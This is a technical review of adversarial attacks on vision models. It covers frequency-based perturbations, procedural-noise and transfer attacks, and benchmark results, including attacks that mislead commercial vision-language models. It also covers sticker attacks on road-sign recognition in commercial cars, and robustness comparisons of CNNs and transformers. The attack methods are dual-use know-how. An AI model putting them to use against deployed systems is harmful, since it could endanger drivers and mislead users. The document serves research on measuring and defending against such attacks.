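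A ViT's patch layer is a convolution with a large stride. When Caro and colleagues gave each patch its own weights instead of sharing them across patches, the perturbations moved to still lower frequencies. Smaller patches moved them to higher frequencies, as the theory about kernel size predicts.

None of these changes made the networks safe. PGD misled every CIFAR-10 model, including the fully connected ones and the ViTs, on at least 99.7% of images. An attack this strong can hide differences in how large a perturbation each network can withstand.

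### Middle or high frequencies

In Tsuzuku and Sato's tests on ImageNet, the most damaging waves were in the middle of the frequency range, whereas Caro and colleagues, whose main experiments used CIFAR-10, describe a bias towards high frequencies. Part of the disagreement comes from the difference in datasets. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, trained a ResNet-50 on each of three datasets and measured the gradient of the loss with respect to each frequency. The models were most sensitive to middle frequencies on ImageNet, high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and low frequencies on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

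Networks seem to depend less on low frequencies when their input images are small. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images with 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies removed. Accuracy fell by only about 2% on CIFAR-10, but by about 10% on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images, and by about 35% on ImageNet. They also restricted PGD to one frequency at a time. High frequencies worked best against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and low frequencies worked best against an adversarially trained one. On the two ImageNet datasets, adversarial training made the networks more robust across the spectrum without reversing which frequencies worked best.

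The frequencies of adversarial examples probably depend on both the dataset and the model's own frequency bias, as *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) concludes. Maiya and colleagues attribute them to the dataset alone, but Caro and colleagues found large differences between architectures trained on the same images.

The two papers also measured different things. Tsuzuku and Sato added one fixed wave at a time and counted changed labels. Caro and colleagues used PGD to build a new perturbation for each image, then measured mainly the frequency below which half of the perturbation's energy falls. That measure tends to give high values because an image has many more high-frequency waves than low-frequency ones. If a perturbation's energy were spread evenly over all waves within a circle in the two-dimensional spectrum, half of it would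 lie above 71% of the highest frequency. Yin and colleagues found that the energy of PGD perturbations for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was spread about evenly, and they called these perturbations high-frequency only in comparison with photographs, whose energy is mostly at low frequencies.

PGD adds some fine detail of its own. Maiya and colleagues point out that an L-infinity attack uses only the sign of the gradient, which turns smooth waves into square waves with higher frequencies. An L-infinity perturbation can therefore look finer than the pattern the network is sensitive to.

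Caro and colleagues' claim also compares architectures. A CNN can be most sensitive to middle frequencies and still be more sensitive to high ones than a fully connected network is. For transformers, however, the claim does conflict with Krishnamachari and colleagues' measurements, in which an ImageNet ViT was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, while several CNNs became less sensitive at high frequencies. Both comparisons used ready-made ImageNet models, so neither held training fixed.

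Krishnamachari and colleagues also showed that training can move the sensitive band without any change to the architecture. When they added a loss penalty that discouraged a network from depending on chosen frequencies, PGD perturbations shifted to the remaining frequencies, as expected for an attack that follows the gradient. A ResNet-50 that they pushed towards low frequencies on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 78.3% on heavily blurred images, compared with 18.6% after ordinary training, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 94.9% to 87.1%. Small kernels therefore favour some frequencies, but they don't determine which ones a trained network uses.

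### Procedural noise

An attacker can also use patterns more varied than a single wave that still have only a few adjustable settings. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and colleagues (2018) took two kinds of noise from computer graphics, where artists use them to create textures such as clouds or marble. Perlin noise assigns random slopes to the points of a grid and blends smoothly between them. Co and colleagues passed the result through a sine function, which produces winding bands. Gabor noise scatters many copies of a short wave that fades out at its edges. CNNs trained on photographs tend to learn similar fading waves as kernels in their first layer.

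Each kind of noise had four settings, such as wavelength and direction. Co and colleagues drew 1,000 random patterns of each kind, limited the change to 16 on the 0–255 scale, and tested them on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. In the table of error rates, one column is for a single Perlin pattern added to every image, and the last is for an attacker who can choose the worst of the 1,000 Perlin patterns for each image.

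| Network | Clean images | One pattern for all | Worst of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% | 98.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% | 96.3% |
| Inception v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% | 93.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% | 87.0% |
| The same, adversarially trained | 20.1% | 45.9% | 79.4% |

The often-quoted 98.3% error rate for Perlin noise on VGG-19 was measured by letting the attacker choose a different pattern for each image, and it includes photographs that the model already misclassified. Random noise caused far fewer errors, with rates from 37.5% to 57.1% even when the attacker could choose the most damaging of 10,000 patterns. Typical Perlin patterns were also effective. On Inception v3, half of them caused errors on more than 57% of images, compared with about 27% for random noise.

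Because it has so few settings, the attack needs little access to the network. Co and colleagues used an optimiser to choose the settings based on Inception v3's output probabilities, and the attack succeeded on 91.6% of images that the network had classified correctly. It was limited to 100 queries per image and needed seven on average when it succeeded. A general-purpose black-box attack succeeded on 36.7% of images under the same limit. It reached 96.9% when the limit was raised to 10,000 queries, with an average of 888.

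The noise also disturbed the object detector YOLOv3 on everyday scenes. Three quarters of the Perlin patterns at least halved its mean average precision. The detector found far fewer people, though its precision for them rose slightly, which suggests that the noise mostly hid people and seldom created false ones. Such errors would affect surveillance cameras and self-driving cars.

Co and colleagues think the noise works because it overloads the network with simple features from its early layers. Gabor noise resembles first-layer kernels, and most patterns did not push images towards any particular class, which both support this explanation. But all five networks were convolutional, so the experiment can't show that convolution is responsible. *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (2021) later added attacks based on Simplex and Worley noise, which are also used in graphics.

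Adversarial training gave only partial protection. The defended network in the table was trained on gradient attacks computed on several models. Co and colleagues suspect these attacks were mostly high-frequency. Gabor patterns with broader bands were more effective against all the networks, and this correlation was strongest for the defended one.

### Frequency and robustness in 2025 and 2026

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, tested which frequencies in a perturbation reduce accuracy. They took images altered by PGD, removed all frequencies above a cutoff and gradually raised the cutoff. For ordinary CNNs on CIFAR-10, accuracy at the lowest cutoffs was nearly the same on altered and clean images. As the cutoff rose, accuracy on the altered images increased to about 40%, then fell to zero once the perturbation's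 high frequencies were included. For transformers, accuracy was already 10 to 20 percentage points lower on altered images than on clean ones when only low frequencies remained.

This agrees with Caro and colleagues' finding that attacks on transformers use lower frequencies. Adversarial training had a similar effect on CNNs. When Chen and colleagues swapped frequency bands between clean and altered images, middle and high frequencies misled an ordinary ResNet-18, while low and middle frequencies misled an adversarially trained one.

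Chen and colleagues suggest that filtering out the harmful frequencies can protect a CNN, but the filter would help only against an attacker who doesn't know about it. Yin and colleagues explained in 2019 that ordinary networks are sensitive to nearly all frequencies, so an attacker can search for a perturbation that passes through the filter. They expected JPEG compression, which several proposed defences used to remove fine detail, to fail for the same reason. Even against PGD images made without the filter in mind, the best accuracy in Chen and colleagues' test was only about 40%.

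The dataset also affects which frequencies transformers depend on. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) analysed PGD perturbations and found that an ordinary ViT trained on ImageNet depended less on high frequencies than the corresponding CIFAR-10 model. The ordinary ViT still depended more on middle frequencies than an adversarially trained ViT or a classifier built on the features of a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

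Relying more on lower frequencies exposes a model to other attacks. The survey *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes attacks that change the phase of an image's waves, which moves its stripes slightly, without changing their strength. These attacks reduced accuracy more steeply in transformers, which depend heavily on low-frequency phase, than in ResNets. The survey also warns that many early comparisons used large, extensively pretrained transformers and smaller CNNs.

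How training changes a model's use of frequencies is still unclear. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer on low-frequency and high-frequency corruptions. This changed the model's attention and the way its predictions developed from layer to layer, but they found no fundamental change when they broke its internal activity down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. The model may have learned to combine much the same features differently, in which case an attacker could still exploit them.

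## Attacks on models the attacker cannot inspect

PGD needs the gradient of the network it attacks. Computing that gradient requires the network's weights, which companies seldom publish for their products. A transfer attack instead uses the gradient of another network, called the surrogate. Transfer attacks often succeed when both networks are CNNs, and less often when the surrogate is a CNN and the target is a transformer. They mostly failed in the largest test on commercial cars.

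### What the attacker knows

In the usual setting, the attacker has full access to a surrogate classifier but does not know the target's architecture, weights or training data. The attacker does know what the target is for and has correctly labelled images of the right kind. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses this setting. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds the restriction that the attacker never sees the target's outputs. Co and colleagues' search for the best noise settings, by contrast, depended on the target's output probabilities.

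Attackers can also combine surrogate models with queries to the target. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) used surrogates trained on ImageNet, including a ResNet-50, to improve an attack that queries a CLIP transformer, even though CLIP was trained differently.

### Why errors carry over

Write $g_S$ for the surrogate's gradient and $g_T$ for the target's. If the attacker moves the image a small L2 distance ε along $g_S$, the target's loss rises by about

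$$\varepsilon\,\|g_T\|\cos\varphi,$$

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. The gradients don't have to be very similar. In a space of 150,528 pixel values, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√150,528, or 0.0026. A cosine of 0.05 means that the gradients are nearly at right angles, yet a step along $g_S$ would still change the target's loss about 19 times as much as a random step of the same length.

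Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that attacks transfer between models because adversarial perturbations line up with a model's weights, and different models learn similar weights for the same task. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites later work in which attacks on similar architectures produced similar perturbations. Tsuzuku and Sato found that the same wave can disturb several CNNs, which helps explain why CNNs in particular would err in similar directions. Perturbations for transformers tend to have lower frequencies, so one computed on a CNN is probably less effective against transformers.

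Shared training can matter more than shared architecture in determining how well an attack transfers. CLIP has a transformer version and a CNN version. Yu and colleagues computed perturbations on the transformer version, using pictures with almost no content (random noise or the average of a dataset), and added the perturbations to real photographs. They transferred better to CLIP's CNN version than to ALBEF and TCL, two other models that process images with transformers. The gradients for the nearly empty pictures also aligned better between the two versions of CLIP.

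### Smoothing the gradient

An attack that fits the surrogate too closely transfers badly. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, tried to prevent this by optimising one perturbation over many shifted copies of the image:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_t w_t\,L(T_t x',y).$$

Here $T_t$ shifts the image by *t*, and the weights $w_t$ are smaller for larger shifts. With shifts of up to seven pixels in each direction, there are 15 × 15 = 225 shifted copies, and every attack step needs a gradient for each copy.

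Let *g*(*z*) be the gradient of the loss at an image *z*. By the chain rule, the gradient for each copy has to move back by the amount that the copy was shifted:

$$\nabla_{x'}\sum_t w_t\,L(T_t x',y)=\sum_t w_t\,T_{-t}\,g(T_t x').$$

Dong and colleagues then assume that a small shift hardly changes the gradient, so that $g(T_t x')\approx g(x')$. The right-hand side becomes a weighted sum of shifted copies of a single gradient, which is a convolution with a kernel *W* made of the weights:

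$$\sum_t w_t\,T_{-t}\,g(x')=W*g(x').$$

One gradient, smoothed by a 15×15 kernel, replaces 225 gradients.

Shift invariance does not imply that the gradient stays the same when the image shifts, although Dong and colleagues use it to justify that assumption. If a network is exactly invariant, then $L(T_t x)=L(x)$, and differentiating both sides gives $g(T_t x)=T_t\,g(x)$, so the gradient moves with the image. Shifting each gradient back restores $g(x)$, so the average over all shifted copies is $g(x)$ with no smoothing. Replacing that average with a smoothed gradient is valid only if the gradient is already smooth or stays in place while the image moves. Dong and colleagues checked that the loss of four networks varied smoothly over shifts of up to ten pixels, but this is only weak evidence about the gradients.

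Smoothing the gradient changes the attack, whatever the justification for it. If the gradient values along a row of pixels are 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on, an attack that uses only their signs brightens and darkens alternate pixels. After smoothing with the weights ¼, ½, ¼, every value away from the ends is 1, so the attack brightens the whole row and the perturbation loses its finest detail.

This probably explains why the method works best against defended models. Adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to high frequencies, and defences that denoise or compress the image remove fine patterns before classification. Dong and colleagues offer a different but compatible explanation, that defended networks base their answers on different regions of the image than the surrogate does, so a perturbation has to be less specific to the surrogate's regions to fool them.

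Smoothing produced large gains in 2019. It raised the rate at which FGSM examples computed on a ResNet-152 misled a classifier behind a denoising network from 3.6% to 24.4%. The strongest version combined smoothing with four surrogates used at once, random resizing of the image, and momentum, in which each step also follows a running average of earlier gradients. It misled eight defences in 82% of cases on average, compared with 62% without smoothing.

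### Following the skip connections

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, change how the gradient travels back through the surrogate. A block in a ResNet adds its input to the output of its convolutions, $z_{i+1}=z_i+f_{i+1}(z_i)$. For three blocks, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_0}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_3}\Big(1+\frac{\partial f_3}{\partial z_2}\Big)\Big(1+\frac{\partial f_2}{\partial z_1}\Big)\Big(1+\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial z_0}\Big).$$

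In each bracket, the 1 comes from the skip connection and the other term from the convolutions. Multiplying out the brackets gives eight terms, one for each path from the output back to the input. The skip-gradient method multiplies every convolutional term by a factor γ below 1, so the contribution of a path through the convolutions of *m* blocks falls to $\gamma^m$ of its original value. With γ = 0.2, the path through all three sets of convolutions keeps 0.8% of its weight, while the path through only the skip connections keeps all of it.

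Multiplying the convolutional terms by γ can reverse the direction in which the attack moves a pixel. For example, if two blocks each have a single number as input and output, and their convolutional terms are −1.5 and 0.5, the true gradient is proportional to (1 − 1.5)(1 + 0.5) = −0.75. With γ = 0.2 it becomes (1 − 0.3)(1 + 0.1) = 0.77. The altered gradient is wrong for the surrogate, but the attacker's goal is to fool the target.

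Wu and colleagues first tested favouring skip connections on a ResNet-18. Ignoring the convolutions of the last two blocks raised the success rate against VGG-19 from 52.5% to 62.1%. They then attacked Inception v3 using PGD with a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale. Favouring skip connections with γ = 0.5 raised the success rate from 22.8% to 36.7% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and from 36.0% to 65.5% with DenseNet-201, a CNN with far more skip connections. Against adversarially trained networks, smoothing the gradient worked better than favouring skip connections, and combining the two worked best.

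*Skip Connections Matter* (2020) introduced the Skip Gradient Method, which computes an attack on a surrogate network and gives more weight to the gradients that pass through its skip connections. The paper suggests that these connections carry simple features from early layers, which differ less from one network to another than later features do. The weakness is a property of the surrogate rather than the target, although the paper calls it architectural. Attacks computed on a ResNet-152 misled VGG-19, which has no skip connections, 79.9% of the time with the method and 45.0% without it. A company therefore cannot protect its product by leaving skip connections out, because the attacker chooses the surrogate. Transformers also have skip connections, so the weakness is not specific to convolutional networks. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) has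 since extended the method.

### The methods in a 2026 benchmark

Papers on transfer attacks often compare a new method with weak or unrelated older ones, so Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested more than a hundred attacks under the same conditions in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. Several newer attacks were no better than a method from 2021. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures that each target misclassified. All the perturbations come from a ResNet-50, with a budget of 16/255. The first row is a PGD-like attack with momentum, and each of the next two rows adds one method to it. Swin is a transformer that limits attention to small windows, and DiffPure is a defence that cleans the image with a diffusion model before classifying it.

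| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 40.6 | 13.3 |
| With smoothing | 57.9 | 38.9 | 15.3 | 19.0 | 41.7 | 32.3 |
| With skip gradients | 73.2 | 45.9 | 18.9 | 41.9 | 41.3 | 15.0 |
| OPS | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 | 60.9 | 88.9 |

Smoothing more than doubled the success rate against DiffPure, barely changed it against VGG-16 and Inception v3, and lowered it against Swin. This fits the explanation based on fine detail. Skip gradients helped against every undefended model but hardly at all against the two defended ones.

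The adversarially trained network misclassified about 40% of the pictures under nearly every older attack, including the weakest. It probably gets many of those pictures wrong even without an attack.

OPS, the strongest attack in the benchmark, averages gradients over many transformations of the image and many small random perturbations. It nearly closes the gap between CNNs and transformers, but Liang and colleagues point out that such searches take much more computation. Their own method distorts the image as a change of camera angle would. For attacks built on ResNet-50 and tested on ConViT, a transformer with some built-in bias toward nearby patches, it raised the success rate from 13.7% to 49.3%. Rotating, scaling and shearing alone gave 41.3%, and bending the image like rubber gave 23.0%, so more distortion does not always help.

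Forcing a particular wrong answer is harder than causing any error. In the benchmark's targeted tests, the method with the highest average success rate produced the chosen label for 80.5% of pictures on VGG-16 and 41.5% on the ViT, but only 0.2% on the adversarially trained network.

### From CNNs to transformers and back

In the benchmark, attacks computed on a transformer worked no better on other transformers than on CNNs, so architecture is probably not the main obstacle. An attack designed for transformers and computed on a ViT misled four CNNs and three other transformers at the same rate, 69%. Skip-gradient attacks computed on ResNet-50 misled three other CNNs in 65% of cases on average and four transformers in 34%. The two attacks use different methods, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that part of the gap in the ResNet-50 results comes from the targets, because VGG-16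 and MobileNet are easy to mislead with almost any surrogate.

*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) adds results for Mixer and ResMLP, which have neither attention nor ordinary convolutions. Attacks computed on a ViT and a Swin transformer were significantly more successful against these models than attacks computed on CNNs. Mixer and ResMLP cut the image into patches, as transformers do, which may explain why attacks computed on transformers transfer to them better.

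Patches that attackers print and place in a scene can also transfer between models. In *Vision Transformers* (2025), patches designed for convolutional object detectors misled transformer classifiers at rates from 40.0% to 99.97%. The lowest and highest rates both came from base-size ViTs with 16×16-pixel input patches but different pretraining, so training must account for most of the difference. The rate for DINOv3, a more recent model, was 65.2%.

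Most current vision-language models use transformers as image encoders. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) lists LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL as examples, and it uses CLIP's transformer as the surrogate, as most attacks on image encoders now do. CNNs still appear in groups of surrogates. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) used two CNNs and a ViT together to attack five commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The commercial models' average accuracy was 79.2% on clean images, 74.7% under the momentum attack, 56.8% under the best earlier method, and lower still under the paper's own method. The test does not show how much the CNNs contributed, and the commercial models, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

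Newer models seem harder to mislead, though not immune. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports results for *SGA*, an attack that alters both a picture and its caption, with ALBEF as the surrogate. The target models had to judge whether the picture and caption matched. The attack had success rates of about 69% on two small GPT-4.1 models, compared with 33% and 47% on two small GPT-5 models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) gives examples in which GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered picture of a pizza as if it showed elephants. These examples were selected, so they show that such attacks remain possible but not that they are reliable.

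### Which products still use CNNs

CNNs such as MobileNet and the smaller YOLO detectors were built for devices with little computing power, so they suit cameras and driver assistance, but this does not show how many products still use them in 2026. Car makers keep their sign-reading software closed, and Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, knew of no general way to reverse-engineer it. An attacker therefore has to guess the architecture and cannot tell from a failed attack whether the car runs a CNN.

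### Road signs and commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-reading system. Later work also tested single vehicles. At the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues presented a study of whether such results hold for cars in general.

Researchers borrowed or rented four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 and tested three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the detector. None of the attacks had public code, so they rebuilt them with advice from the original authors. They computed each attack on two convolutional detectors, YOLOv5 and a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, which made five pairs of car and sign. With three attacks and two detectors, this gave 30 combinations. They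 drove each car past each sign three times on an empty rooftop car park, in steady sunlight.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, both involving stop signs and the same car, the attack succeeded in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between detectors in the original papers. The published rates also poorly predicted which attack would work. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one with a published rate of 18.9% hid the stop sign in all three runs.

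One likely reason is that many cars remember signs. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment of the approach. If it succeeds with probability *x* in each of *m* independent moments, it hides the sign with probability

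$$x^m,$$

while an attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once and does so with probability

$$1-(1-x)^m.$$

For *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, these are 3% and 97%.

With this kind of calculation, the average success rate of the three hiding attacks on six other detectors fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. The true figure could be higher, because successive views of one sign are not independent. But no attack can hide a sign along the whole approach more often than it does at its least favourable distance. One of the three attacks, even with full access to the detector, succeeded 56.8% of the time on average over all distances, but only 10% of the time at its least favourable distance, five to ten metres.

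Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the one car that an attack misled had memory. The cars may also differ from the surrogates in architecture, training data, camera and the confidence they require before reporting a sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that the vulnerable car's maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, which would make a sign easier to hide, but they could not check this from outside.

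The test conditions may have made the cars look safer than they are on the road. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 miles per hour, so a car had about 22 seconds to recognise a sign visible from 50 metres away. At 30 miles per hour it would have less than four seconds. They also tested only hiding attacks on the cars. In their calculations for one published method, the version that makes a false stop sign appear had a transfer success rate of 64.2%, compared with 12.4% for the version that hides a real one.

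## Whether transformers and newer convolutional networks are safer

Road tests on commercial cars cannot show whether a different architecture would have resisted the stickers better. Transformers have had a reputation for greater robustness since 2021. An experiment can show that convolution itself is a weakness only if it changes only the architecture and attacks each model with methods suited to it. Few comparisons meet both conditions, and the apparent advantage of transformers has shrunk as comparisons have improved.

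### ResNet-50 against a small transformer

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) criticised two studies that had favoured transformers. Both compared ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, to a ViT with about 86 million. The models also differed in training data, length of training and augmentation (random changes to the training images).

Bai and colleagues instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a ViT with 22 million parameters. They trained both on ImageNet for 100 epochs, and the two reached almost the same accuracy, 76.9% and 76.8%. When AutoAttack could change each pixel value by at most 0.001, a quarter of one brightness step, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. With the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, both fell to zero. A useful comparison therefore needed adversarial training, which gave these results at 4/255:

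| Network | Activation function | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

Replacing ResNet-50's ReLU activation function with GELU, a smooth version that is standard in transformers, was enough to close a nine-point gap under AutoAttack. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 as its input crosses zero, while the slope of GELU rises only from 0.42 to 0.58 as its input goes from −0.1 to 0.1. With GELU, a gradient computed at one point therefore better approximates the gradient at nearby points, which helps the attack used in adversarial training find stronger examples.

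Bai and colleagues still trained the two networks with different recipes. Adversarial training of ResNet-50 collapsed with AdamW, the optimiser used for DeiT-S, and became unstable with strong augmentation. With the CNN's recipe, DeiT-S's accuracy under PGD fell to 31.9%. If they had used that recipe for both, the CNN with GELU would have led by eight points, so identical training can favour one network as much as different training can.

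### Unusual pictures and the case for attention

DeiT-S kept an advantage on ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that are hard to recognise. Without adversarial training, it scored 12.2% and ResNet-50 scored 3.2%. The best of several training recipes raised ResNet-50 only to 6.3%, and training ResNet-50 to imitate DeiT-S did not transfer the advantage either. Bai and colleagues attributed the advantage to attention, but DeiT-S also differs from ResNet-50 in how it divides up the image, normalises its values and arranges its layers.

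ConvNeXt separates some of these factors. It is a ResNet rebuilt with features from transformers, including patches as input, GELUs and fewer normalisation layers. It has 7×7 kernels and no attention. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) compares it with the transformer Swin. Their smallest versions have almost the same number of parameters and need the same amount of computation. ConvNeXt scored 24.2% on ImageNet-A and Swin 21.6%, and ConvNeXt's error score on corrupted images was also lower (53.2 against 62.0). A network therefore doesn't need attention to do well on such pictures. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) reached a similar conclusion by adding elements of transformer design to CNNs.

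Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, objected to matching the models' training recipes. They argued that Bai and colleagues had weakened DeiT by cutting its training from 300 epochs to 100 and removing some of its usual techniques. Pinto and colleagues kept each model's standard recipe and pretrained nearly all of the models on the same large dataset.

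In one test, 13 models trained on images that each joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, either of which was enough to determine the label. Randomly replacing the photograph after training hardly affected any of the models, while replacing the digit reduced all of them to roughly chance. Both CNNs and transformers had learned the digit, which was easier, and ignored the photograph. In another test, swapping the background for one from a different class lowered accuracy by 3.5 points for the base-size ConvNeXt, 4.3 for the ViT and 4.5 for Swin. The largest ViT relied least on texture, but the Swin models relied on it more than ConvNeXts of the same size.

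Pinto and colleagues found that neither transformers nor newer convolutional networks were better overall. Their comparison can help someone choose between finished models, but it can't isolate the effect of convolution and did not include adversarial attacks.

### Replacing attention with convolution

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) came closest to a controlled experiment on adversarial robustness in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*. They trained three kinds of network with the same recipe. ConvNeXt reduces the resolution in stages, like a ResNet, while a ViT keeps the same grid of patches throughout. Isotropic ConvNeXt has a ViT's layout but uses convolutions instead of attention.

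They also varied the stem, the part that first turns pixels into features. A patch stem cuts the image into separate squares in one step. A convolutional stem reaches the same resolution through several small convolutions with stride 2. All the networks in the table have between 22 and 29 million parameters and had 300 epochs of adversarial training against L-infinity attacks with a budget of 4/255. The last two columns show accuracy under L2 and L1 attacks, which were not used in training. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values.

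| Network | Stem | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Patch | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt | Patch | 44.2% | 36.6% | 14.9% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 45.9% | 49.2% | 27.9% |
| ViT | Patch | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT | Convolutional | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |

With patch stems, isotropic ConvNeXt and the ViT were within a point of each other on every measure of robustness, so replacing attention with convolution made almost no difference. With convolutional stems, the ViT was 2.2 points ahead under L-infinity attacks but slightly behind under L1 attacks. The stem mattered much more. A convolutional stem raised accuracy under L2 attacks by 10 to 13 points in all three designs. These gains are hard to reconcile with the idea that convolution makes a network fragile. Singh and colleagues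 do not know why the stem helps so much against attacks not used in training.

Training mattered about as much. Starting from random weights, with light augmentation and only 50 epochs, ConvNeXt with a patch stem reached 37.1% under L-infinity attacks and the ViT reached 31.8%. Both gained about 12 points when they started from weights already trained on clean images and were trained for longer with strong augmentation. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) similarly reports that a better recipe raised a ViT from 28.8% to 34.6% under AutoAttack.

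A CNN can do well with a training recipe designed for a transformer. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) describes one designed for XCiT. Singh and colleagues list results of 44.4% for a ConvNeXt trained with this recipe and 41.8% for an XCiT of similar size.

Among the larger models, which have about 87 million parameters, the ViT still withstood L2 and L1 attacks better than ConvNeXt. With convolutional stems and 250 epochs of training, the ViT had 56.3% accuracy under L2 attacks against ConvNeXt's 49.1%, and 32.1% under L1 attacks against 23.3%. ConvNeXt was slightly ahead under L-infinity attacks, with 56.1% against 54.7%. Attention may not be the reason for the ViT's advantage. Among the small models, isotropic ConvNeXt also did better than ordinary ConvNeXt under L2 and L1 attacks, although neither has attention. Swin, which has attention but reduces the resolution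 in stages, scored only 47.9% under L2 attacks and 23.9% under L1 attacks at the larger size. Both results suggest that the ViT's constant resolution is the reason, but Singh and colleagues did not train a large isotropic ConvNeXt, which would have tested this directly.

### The RobustBench rankings

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. It excludes defences that rely on randomness or hide the gradient, because these often only make a network look robust. The table below shows selected entries for ImageNet with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The ranks come from the tables distributed with the software as of May 2026. Those tables leave out some models from the full leaderboard, and their newest ImageNet entries date from 2024.

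| Rank | Architecture | Type | Year | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swin-L | Transformer | 2023 | 78.6% | 59.7% |
| 2 | Swin-L | Transformer | 2023 | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| 4 | ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L | Both combined | 2024 | 81.5% | 58.5% |
| 5 | ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 2023 | 78.0% | 58.5% |
| 7 | ConvNeXt-L, convolutional stem | CNN | 2023 | 77.0% | 57.7% |
| 12 | ViT-B, convolutional stem | Transformer | 2023 | 76.3% | 54.7% |
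| 17 | Wide ResNet-101 variant | CNN | 2023 | 73.4% | 48.9% |
| 25 | ResNet-50 | CNN | 2020 | 64.0% | 35.0% |

The second and fifth entries are a good comparison because both come from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023). According to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), the two models shared a 300-epoch training recipe and have 196.5 and 197.8 million parameters. The transformer's lead of 1.1 points is 54 of the 5,000 test images. For the base-size models from the same study, the lead is 17 images. Gaps this small could come from chance differences between training runs. ConvNeXt-L leads ResNet-50, another CNN, by over 23 points, but it is also far larger and had a better training recipe.

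The 2023 study credits the progress mainly to modern design choices, including patches as input, larger kernels, and fewer activation and normalisation layers. Part of this explanation is doubtful. Singh and colleagues got better results by replacing the patch stem with small convolutions. Larger kernels added less than one point in Gavrikov and Keuper's adversarially trained ResNets, but these were small networks trained on CIFAR-10. Nobody seems to have changed only the kernel size in an adversarially trained ConvNeXt on ImageNet.

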